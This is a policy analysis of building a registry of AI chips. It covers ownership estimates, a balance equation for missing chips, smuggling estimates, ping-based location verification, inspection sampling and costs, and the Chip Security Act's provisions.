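Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. The AI developer xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, had roughly 3 per cent. The remaining fifth, about 4 million H100-equivalents, belonged to everyone else, from smaller cloud companies to universities.

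That fifth is too large to leave out if the registry is to support Buterin's proposal, which aims to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90 per cent. If the five companies, xAI and every company in China declared all their chips correctly, the registry would cover 79 per cent of the computing power and would still have to cover more than half of the rest to meet that target. If the Chinese companies refused, it would have to cover about three-quarters of the rest. Barnett expects the number of dispersed chips to rise, even though the largest owners' share is also rising.

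These figures are estimates based on revenue and spending, not counts of chips. Nvidia tells investors that about half its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, analysts estimate how much each one spends, and Epoch AI checks the result against what the customers report spending on buildings and equipment. For example, analysts thought Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of that revenue in 2024. If the share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget while Meta was rapidly increasing its spending, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* raises the share to about 13 per cent.

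These sales estimates are careful, but they cannot replace a registry. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of them could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and the totals still include retired chips. The totals also measure computing power, while the length of a registry depends on the number of chips. One B200 counts as more than two H100s in the totals but needs only one record.

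Researchers know much less about where the chips are. Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters and China had 15 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment still used the US figure in 2026. China's 15 per cent is consistent with the 5 per cent above because the first is based on where clusters are and the second on who owns the chips, and their data and dates differ. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres suited to advanced AI in only 32 countries.

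Epoch AI was tracking 96 of the largest AI sites in November 2026, 76 of them in operation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that the sites it tracks contain less than half of the world's AI computing power. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which buildings house most of that computing power, though they can name the likely owner of about four-fifths of it.

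### New chips and old ones

New chips are much easier to enter in the registry than those already in use, because they come from few companies. Figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon supplied 97 per cent of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Each company could send the registry its chips' identifying numbers as the chips left the packaging plant.

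For chips already in use, the registry would have to start by asking their owners. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, each country declares its data centres that contain AI chips, counts the chips and keeps the list up to date. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the chips is there. One argument for asking early is that owners have the least reason to lie while no restriction is in force. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips if they expect a worldwide ban, and might refuse to declare chips at military sites no matter when they are asked.

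The registrar would check the declarations against chipmakers' sales records. These show the first buyer, often a server maker, whose own records show the next. For older chips that have changed hands several times, the records may stop at a reseller that has closed. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. Such notices would add old chips to the registry as their owners sold them, though a chip that stayed with its first owner would never appear.

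Power and satellite data can reveal owners who don't declare their chips. Satellites can spot a new data centre, and infrared images can show that it is running, because it stays at much the same temperature all day. Neither method reliably shows whether the computers inside are for AI. A hall with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, which wouldn't make it stand out, since around 500 data centres already had capacity for more than 10 megawatts when Scher and Thiergart wrote. They think searching for buildings could work for clusters of more than 50,000 chips but would be unreliable for smaller ones.

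As sales grow, the chips already in use make up a smaller share of total computing power each year. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a registry that listed only new chips would cover about 84 per cent of all computing power after two years, but it would omit every AI chip in use today.

Chips designed and made in China are a separate gap, because their makers would not report to the United States. In 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, while Nvidia's official exports were on hold. By the Voronoi figures, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of that year. That is only 3 per cent of the total, but it exceeds the higher of Barnett's two figures for training a leading model. Epoch assumes that all of Huawei's chips went to Chinese customers, because it has found no sign of large sales outside China. It does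 not track China's smaller chip designers.

US officials could estimate Chinese production from the supply of advanced memory and chip-making machines, which only a few companies make. This would give them a total but no serial numbers, owners or addresses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts to estimate the total from outside government and expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. Individual records would have to come from China, so a registry complete enough to support a worldwide limit would need either one international list or two national lists that each side could check.

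### The balance equation

Once makers have reported what they shipped, the registry can work out how many chips are missing:

*U* = *S* − *R* − *D* − *T*

*S* is the number of chips shipped, *R* the number registered as in use or in storage, *D* the number scrapped and *T* the number in transit. *U* is the number unexplained. Suppose makers have shipped 1,000,000 chips, owners have registered 930,000 and scrapped 20,000, and 15,000 are on their way to a buyer. Then

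*U* = 1,000,000 − 930,000 − 20,000 − 15,000 = 35,000

or 3.5 per cent of the chips shipped.

The 35,000 missing chips are only 3.5 per cent of the total, but they are more than three times the lower of Barnett's figures for training a leading model. How serious the gap is depends mostly on how those chips are distributed. It is a paperwork problem if 7,000 owners each forgot to register five chips, but if one owner has all 35,000, that owner has a training cluster outside the records. Officials should therefore break *U* down by each chip's last known holder before deciding whether to worry.

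They should compare serial numbers as well as totals. If an owner registers one chip twice and omits another, the totals will match, but the serial numbers will show both mistakes.

The result is accurate only if all four inputs are. Public estimates of *S* can be off by a factor of 1.5, so the million chips shipped could really be anywhere from 670,000 to 1.5 million, and *U* anywhere from about −300,000 to 535,000. The equation is therefore useful only with the makers' own records.

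*T* can be far larger than the 15,000 in the example. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of all those ever sold, were not yet running at the end of 2025. Someone who wanted to hide 35,000 chips could report them as "in transit", so each shipment needs a list of serial numbers and a date by which the buyer must confirm that it arrived.

The equation can be used to detect unregistered chips, but not false records in *R*. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly went to China while their serial numbers stayed behind on dummy servers. A registry would have kept counting the real servers in *R*, and *U* would have been zero.

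The public record contains at least two real gaps of this kind. In one, Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to the Bloomberg investigation that Epoch cites. That left about 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent, uncatalogued. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

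The other gap is in customs statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling, but it also has innocent explanations. Customs offices often record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by the next stop on the route, so a Malaysian server sent through Hong Kong could count as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Serial numbers would show which explanation is right, which customs totals cannot do.

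### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar equation for decades. They take the material a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for." Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material.

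Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they come in whole numbers and each has its own serial number, so in principle the error can be zero. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is often dissolved in liquid, and inspectors have to measure it, with some error. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. A lost chip also becomes obsolete within several years, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years.

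In other respects, chips are harder to track than nuclear material. Plutonium gives off radiation that a detector can pick up, but a lost AI chip looks much like any other computer part. Nuclear material is also kept in relatively few places, and most governments have accepted inspections by treaty, whereas AI chips are ordinary commercial goods that any company can resell.

The comparison fails most seriously on how much can go missing before it matters. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the 8-kilogram threshold can stay the same for decades. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. If that number falls threefold a year, a gap of 35,000 chips that was tolerable in 2026 would by 2028 be as serious as a gap of 315,000 would have been in 2026, even if no more chips went missing.

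### Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers have studied smuggled chips more than any other part of the gap. Their estimates come from Monte Carlo models, in which a computer picks a plausible value at random for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range.

CNAS's median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips. The model assumes two routes into China. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, a front company sets itself up as a real cloud provider, buys much larger numbers from server makers and re-exports some of them. As a rough check, the researchers found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, offering about 100,000 H100s in total. They describe these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

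For the export side of its estimate, Epoch compiled a dozen cases from indictments and news reports, covering about 157,000 chips that had allegedly gone to China or were missing. It then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025.

For the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold, as CNAS had done. It assumed that between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypassed the dealers, which brought the estimate to 700,000. Epoch combined the estimates from the two sides, giving more weight to the export side, to reach 660,000, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

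| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward, and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's model of the dealers. Epoch's final range is narrower than the range from either side of its calculation, partly because it averages the two. That narrowing is fully justified only if the two sides' errors are unrelated, and some of the same cases appear on both sides.

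In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. The source could be Epoch's figure of 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000, but ChinaTalk's is in H100-equivalents, and its count of actual chips is lower.

Most of the uncertainty is about the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, which nobody can observe. Epoch's median estimate is 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Before any allowance for false allegations, the total would be about 375,000 if investigators have found 80 per cent of the smuggling, and 3 million if they have found 10 per cent. CSET's *Tracking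 AI Chips* says that smugglers are indisputably diverting chips, but that the exact volume is unknown. A registry would narrow the range because officials could start from a list of missing chips instead of guessing how many cases they had overlooked.

A registry that started at 1,000 chips would miss a smuggler who collected 35,000 chips through 140 orders of 250. Chinese dealers told reporters about orders of about this size, 200 or 300 chips at a time. In Epoch's cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed account for more than 80 per cent of the chips, and the cases with fewer than 1,000 chips account for only 0.3 per cent. But these figures may understate smuggling through small orders, because large schemes are more likely to attract prosecutors and journalists.

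## How to check that a chip is where the record says

At first, the site in a registry entry is only what the owner reports. Most owners will tell the truth, but a false address looks the same in the records as a true one. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments passed on through Southeast Asia.

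US officials secretly put location trackers in some high-risk chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can help investigators follow a suspicious shipment, but a registry needs a check that officials can repeat for millions of chips over several years.

### The five methods CSET compared

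In a comparison published by CSET in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen sorted ways to verify where exported chips are into five groups. In a physical inspection, someone visits the site and looks. In a mail-in inspection, the owner sends chosen chips to an inspector, and in a video inspection, the owner shows them on camera. Inventory software lists the machines a company runs. Geolocation works out a chip's position using signals from satellites (as in GPS), from the networks around the chip, or from a timed exchange of messages with it, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

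The four criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. This means roughly that an outsider can confirm the answer, the answer is precise enough to be useful, a dishonest owner would struggle to fake it, and officials can repeat the check later. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others were not secure enough and some were also weak on verifiability or accuracy.

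| Method | Main weakness | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Needs a lot of staff time | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | Shows that the owner can get hold of the chip, not where it was last week | No |
| Video inspection | The owner can stage the scene | No |
| Inventory software | The operator controls the computer it runs on | No |
| GPS | Signals are weak indoors and easy to fake | No |
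| Position from nearby networks | Depends on insecure public networks | No |
| Ping check | Gives only a rough area, and only for a chip that is switched on and connected | Yes |

The ping check is the least precise of the geolocation methods. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives GPS an accuracy of about 3 to 100 metres and network-based methods about 50 to 500 metres. Ping checks are accurate only to somewhere between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. IAPS still preferred them because a chip's owner could fake a GPS signal with cheap equipment.

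A later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), describes a remote video audit in which the auditor directs the camera around the building. This costs less than a visit, but video is less trustworthy than it was when companies began using it for remote audits, because an owner could now generate it with AI.

### Timing a signed reply

A ping check times the attestation described earlier. A landmark, a trusted server at a known position, sends the challenge and measures how long the chip's signed reply takes to arrive.

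The reply cannot have travelled faster than light, which covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If *t* is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The formula divides by two because the message travels out and back. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, so a registrar who suspects a radio link should use that speed, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

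The formula gives a maximum distance, and the chip is usually much closer. If the chip is 300 kilometres from the landmark, light in a straight fibre would make the round trip in 3 milliseconds. The real cable's detour adds 1.5 milliseconds, network equipment adds 2, and signing the reply on the chip adds 3.5. The total is 10 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

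Delays like these make the check less precise, because each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance, but they cannot make a distant chip look close. A registrar can reduce them by putting landmarks near large data centres, and by sending many challenges and keeping the fastest reply, since congestion varies from moment to moment.

One landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle, and a second narrows that to the area where the two circles overlap. If landmarks 1,200 kilometres apart get replies in 7 and 6 milliseconds, their circles have radii of 700 and 600 kilometres, and the overlap is a strip 100 kilometres wide and about 500 long. A third landmark off to one side would shorten the strip. But if the network adds 2 milliseconds to each reply, the strip grows to 500 kilometres wide and 1,200 long.

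If two circles do not overlap, no single chip could have sent both replies, so either one of the measurements is wrong or the same key is being used in two places.

Timing can also expose a trick that attestation alone would miss, in which a dummy server in Malaysia forwards each challenge to the real chip in China. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so forwarding through fibre adds at least 25 milliseconds, a delay measurable from a landmark in Malaysia. An owner could also slow down a chip's replies to hide its true distance. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that this would make the area where the chip could be suspiciously large, perhaps the whole globe, and so draw the attention the owner wanted to avoid.

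### Which country, or which building

IAPS separates the problem of showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country from the more general problem of locating it anywhere in the world. IAPS thought the technology for the narrower problem was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while the general problem still had several unresolved difficulties.

The difficulty of the narrow problem depends on geography. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so any chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 20 milliseconds is outside mainland China. That limit leaves plenty of time for delays from slow equipment. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to sign and return its reply to a landmark there within 1.4 milliseconds to show the same thing.

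Export enforcement mostly needs to know whether a chip is outside China. A standby registry needs a more precise location, because a limit on large training runs would apply to particular data centres, many of them in the United States. CSET puts the accuracy of a ping check at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In northern Virginia, a circle of that size contains dozens of data centres. A ping check there could support the address in the registry, but it could not confirm which building the chip was in.

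Comparing a chip's response times with its own earlier ones avoids some of this imprecision. If a chip has answered the same landmark in 4 milliseconds every day for a year and then starts taking 9, somebody may have moved it. IAPS, which credits the idea to the researcher Lennart Heim, cautions that a change in the data centre's internet connection could have the same effect. A move of a few miles would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation.

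### Tests on real chips

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration of a ping check on Nvidia H100s that used ordinary rented Google servers as landmarks. This suggests a registry could start with existing data centres and rent most of what it needs.

The remaining dispute is about scale and what the industry will admit. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond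 to a request to confirm this. The H100 demonstration makes Foster's account easy to believe, at least for chips whose owners cooperate.

The check is harder to rely on when owners do not cooperate, because it depends on the device key staying inside the chip. IAPS thought a ping check would deter most cheats but that a technically advanced adversary could still manipulate it. Timing can also mislead, because some schemes estimate distance from the usual speed of internet traffic instead of the physical maximum. This gives a smaller area where the chip could be, but a chip with an unusually fast connection can look closer than it is.

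*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper by Tee and Happel at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a way to identify each GPU by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of by a key. Unlike a stolen key, these peculiarities cannot be copied to another machine. In small-scale tests, the method recognised the same GPU again with up to 100 per cent accuracy. It would have to be almost as accurate in a very large population, because in a registry of a million chips, failing to recognise one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms at every round of checks.

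### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia has its own tool for some of this work, called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software to help combat smuggling.

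Fleet Intelligence began as a management tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as free, open-source software that shows customers their GPUs on a map, monitors the GPUs' health and checks their integrity cryptographically. It locates chips using data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). It therefore resembles both CSET's inventory software, which failed the criteria, and ping checks, which passed. Nvidia has confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

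The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the roughly 136,000 that Megaspeed alone is thought to have imported. Even if every covered GPU were a Blackwell chip with the power of two or three H100s, together they would provide little more than 1 per cent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's total.

The new requirement is also hard to extend to older chips. The H100 can sign a reply, as the demonstration showed, but Nvidia says the attestation Fleet Intelligence relies on works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not give a start date, list the models covered or specify a penalty for cloud companies that decline.

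For a registry, the main limitation is that the customer runs the tool. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. An honest company can use it to prove where its 10,000 chips are, but a dishonest one that no longer has 2,000 of them could connect the other 8,000, and the map would not show that any were missing. To notice, an auditor would need a separate list of all 10,000.

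### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector with such a list does not need to look at every chip on it. Let *p* be the share of listed chips that are missing and *n* the number the inspector picks at random. The chance that one chosen chip is present is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

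If 1 per cent are missing and the inspector checks 300, the result is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The size of the whole fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000. This makes sampling very good at catching large diversions. If the 37 per cent of Megaspeed's chips that Nvidia had not catalogued were missing, seven random checks would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Small losses take many more checks to detect. An inspector would need about 8,000 to have the same chance of noticing 50 missing chips out of 136,000.

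The inspector must choose chips from the registry's list and then ask to see those particular chips, because a sample of the machines in the hall can't reveal that a listed chip is missing. As with the samples in Shavit's scheme, the inspector will still miss any chip that was never on the list.

The formula also assumes that each check is independent. Counting all eight chips in one server is convenient but adds little information. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so if one chip is there, the other seven probably are too. Checking 304 chips in 38 servers therefore gives only 38 independent checks, and the chance of catching a 1 per cent loss falls from about 95 per cent to 32 per cent. To keep the chance at 95 per cent, the inspector has to open about 300 servers, possibly in many different buildings.

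Finally, the inspector may accept a fake. If *q* is the chance of noticing that a selected chip is missing, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. With *q* at one half, 300 checks detect a 1 per cent loss 78 per cent of the time. Verifying a signed reply from each selected chip on site would bring *q* much closer to one.

### Why visits must be unannounced

Advance notice undermines the calculation because the owner can change *p* for the day of the inspection. It could borrow chips from another site, bring back some it had moved away, or fill the racks with replicas, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did.

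The Chip Security Act offers "periodic on-site audits" as one acceptable method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" could mean every March and argues that visits must be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

An owner with several data centres could also move the same chips from one to the next before inspectors arrive. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting the sites at the same time, or by checking device keys, which would show if a chip recorded in Johor on Monday was in Jakarta on Tuesday. Surprise visits can be hard to arrange because data centres restrict entry, and a foreign inspector may need a visa or the host government's permission, either of which could warn the owner. They would be easier for resident inspectors, or for local auditors who can arrive within an hour.

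BIS would struggle to staff the visits. Avellar writes that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the bureau in fiscal 2027 would not fully close its resource gap. Private auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the visits, but there is no system yet for accrediting them.

### CSET's cost model

CSET simulated the two methods that passed its criteria, ping checks and physical inspections, in more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, the researchers modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Ping checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

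By rough arithmetic, checking a chip's location by ping costs far less than inspecting it. Fist and Grunewald's inspection programme would cost $11 million for 30,000 inspections a year, or about $370 each. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a worldwide ping system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over five million chips, even the higher figure is $2.50 per chip for a year of repeated checks. That leaves out the chipmaker's engineering work and the cost of investigating alarms, but pings would still cost less per chip even if these added a good deal.

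The 2024 IAPS report put the cost much lower, at under $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. That is less than half of one year's rent for 100 landmarks at the price Transformer quotes. Some of the difference may be because a system aimed only at likely smuggling routes could use fewer landmarks. CSET's description, "feasible but non-trivial", seems a safer basis for a budget.

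The ten million scenarios are all variations on one model, so they are not independent evidence. If the model leaves out a way of defeating a ping check, every scenario leaves it out too. The measure of success also favours cheap detection over proof. Officials can take a late reply as a sign that something may be wrong with a chip, whereas an inspector can see an empty rack, question the staff and copy the delivery records.

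CSET expects ping checks to help by generating leads for investigators and forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise said it was impossible to know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET also warns that the shortcomings of location verification limit its net value and have received too little attention.

CSET recommends using both methods, with a central ping system to raise alarms and physical inspections to follow them up. Avellar suggests a similar sequence, with video as a possible middle step. Under CSET's proposal, companies could at first choose any method that meets the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could decide whether to require a particular one.

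These checks could produce too many false alarms. If officials check a million chips and 1 per cent do not respond because of repairs, power cuts or network faults, they have 10,000 chips to account for, equal to a third of a year's inspections in Fist and Grunewald's programme. Most will respond again within a few days, so a sensible system would wait before sending an inspector, although this would also give a smuggler those few days.

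### What the checks add to a registry, and what they need from it

A ping check gives a chip's number and rough location. To tell whether the chip is in the right place, officials need a record of where it should be. CSET therefore wants a single body to know the intended location of every chip, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body, which might be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would in effect be keeping a registry.

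Without a registry, a ping check can show that a chip which replies is outside China, but it cannot reveal a chip that never replies, because nobody expects to hear from it. With a registry, officials can list the chips that have stopped answering, set aside those with a confirmed repair or storage entry, and look for a pattern in the rest. Forty silent chips spread across forty companies are probably faulty, but officials should visit a company where 4,000 stop answering on the same night.

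Mobile phones already work somewhat like this. According to IAPS, a phone sends its unique number to the network when it connects, and the network refuses the phone if that number is on a list of stolen phones. The list works because a phone is of little use without a network. An AI chip, however, can train a model for months without connecting to anything outside the building, so a thief can keep it offline and still use it.

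In return, each successful ping check gives the registry dated evidence of roughly where the chip is, which a signature alone would not.

Location checks still miss chips in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar notes, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. Older methods may have to cover these chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to have employees follow a production run from the factory to its destination and account for every sealed crate, which was expensive and open to abuse. Once the buyer has confirmed delivery, the registry could also require signed replies from the chips by a set date, and treat the whole shipment as suspect if none arrive.

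No location check shows who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The example is right, and the registry has operator and end-user fields for that reason. The article concludes that location tracking would require a great deal of infrastructure and add little security. It also claims that tracking chips at scale is simply not feasible. The H100 demonstration counts against that claim, though nobody has yet run such a system across millions of chips.

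Keeping chips connected would be harder for a standby registry than for an export programme. Exporters have a reason to accept checks that help them get licences. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. An American cloud company that needs no export licence has no such reason. Chipmakers could require regular replies as a condition of sale, as Nvidia now plans to do for foreign neoclouds, but that would not bind the owners of chips already sold.

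## How long a registry takes to build

A law could cover chip owners that Nvidia's conditions of sale cannot, but in the United States passing one has so far been the slowest step. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry would take less than a year to build. The main American bill that would allow one dates from May 2025, and Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

### The parts of the job and their order

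A government that wants a registry first needs the legal power to make companies report. Officials then have to write rules on which chips count, who reports what, and how soon after a sale. Engineers have to build the software, owners have to enter the chips they already have, and the office in charge has to hire staff to follow up on records that do not match.

Some of this can happen at the same time. Engineers can start on the software, and managers on hiring, while lawyers are still arguing about the rules, as long as there is money and nobody expects the main fields to change. Owners cannot enter their chips until they know what to report and have somewhere to send it. The total time is therefore roughly

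*T* = *L* + max(*R*, *S*, *H*) + *E*

where *L* is the time to get the legal power, *R* the time to write the rules, *S* the software, *H* the hiring and *E* the entry of existing chips. Take 19 months for *L* and 12 for *R*, which is about what the American bill implies, and assume 9 for the software, 10 for hiring and 6 for entering old chips. The total is 19 + 12 + 6 = 37 months. Finishing the software in three months instead of nine would not bring the registry forward by a day, because the engineers would then be waiting for the rules.

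The database would be small. At two kilobytes a record, 20 million chips would need 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Engineers would spend most of their time connecting it to chipmakers' sales systems, keeping intruders out and matching subsidiaries to their parent companies.

Registering existing chips would go quickly at first, since five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power and presumably know what chips are in their buildings. Most of the six months would be spent finding the small owners and persuading them to answer. Chipmakers could send in the numbers of new chips from the first day the rules applied, without waiting for the existing chips to be registered.

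### What the Chip Security Act would let Commerce record

The Chip Security Act is an anti-smuggling bill by Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan. Its main requirement is that exported AI chips come with some means of showing that they have not gone to a forbidden country. The registry appears in a short enforcement clause in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would let the Commerce Department keep a record of "the location and current end-user" of each covered chip. The same words were in the original bill, the *Chip Security Act* of May 2025.

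Under the clause, Commerce "may" keep the record but has no deadline for doing so, so it could comply with the law without ever starting one. The clause mentions only a chip's location and end user. A separate clause lets Commerce verify who owns an exported chip, but neither mentions operators or lenders, which were among the more revealing entries in the Megaspeed case.

The two texts differ on who has to supply the information. The 2025 bill required it from anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export. That might have missed Megaspeed's suppliers, who needed no licence to sell to a Singapore company. The June 2026 text extends the duty to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export, "physical security" or "oversight", which clearly covers server makers and resellers. It does not name foreign cloud companies that run the chips, although Commerce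 could argue that a company with chips in its own locked hall is responsible for their physical security.

Under the bill, Commerce could verify the location of a chip that "has been exported", but it could demand information for the record only about a chip "being exported". On a natural reading, officials could check the location of a chip sold to Malaysia in 2024 but could not make its seller file a record of it unless somebody moved or resold it. The bill would therefore do little to get existing chips into the registry, even those abroad.

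The June 2026 text also exempts chips inside the United States. The law does not direct Commerce to "apply any requirements or regulations under this section" to these chips, but it does not forbid Commerce from doing so. However, Commerce can demand information only about exports, so a domestic registry would depend on voluntary reporting. The 2025 bill had no such exemption, but its requirements also applied only to exports, so it did not cover domestic chips either.

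The record would leave out most of the world's AI computing power. In Epoch AI's count, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters. If the same share applied to the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, about 12 million of them would be outside the record. China had another 15 per cent, and owners there have no reason to report to Washington. The record could therefore cover at most about a tenth of the total, spread over every other country. That is a sensible place to look for smugglers, but a record used to limit the largest training runs would be missing most of the data centres where they happen.

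A chip that starts in Virginia and moves to Brazil three years later would enter the record only when it left, with no earlier history. The record would at least exclude gaming cards, because the June text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres and requires Commerce to keep adjusting the definition to maintain that limit.

### How the deadlines changed

The 2025 bill would have required location verification for every covered chip before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The June 2026 text puts a study and a public consultation before that requirement.

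| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which methods to use | None before the requirement | 210 days |
| Proposed rules | None | 270 days |
| Requirement in force | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger methods | One year | Two years, then yearly for three more |
| Stronger methods required | Within two years of the study, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the study |

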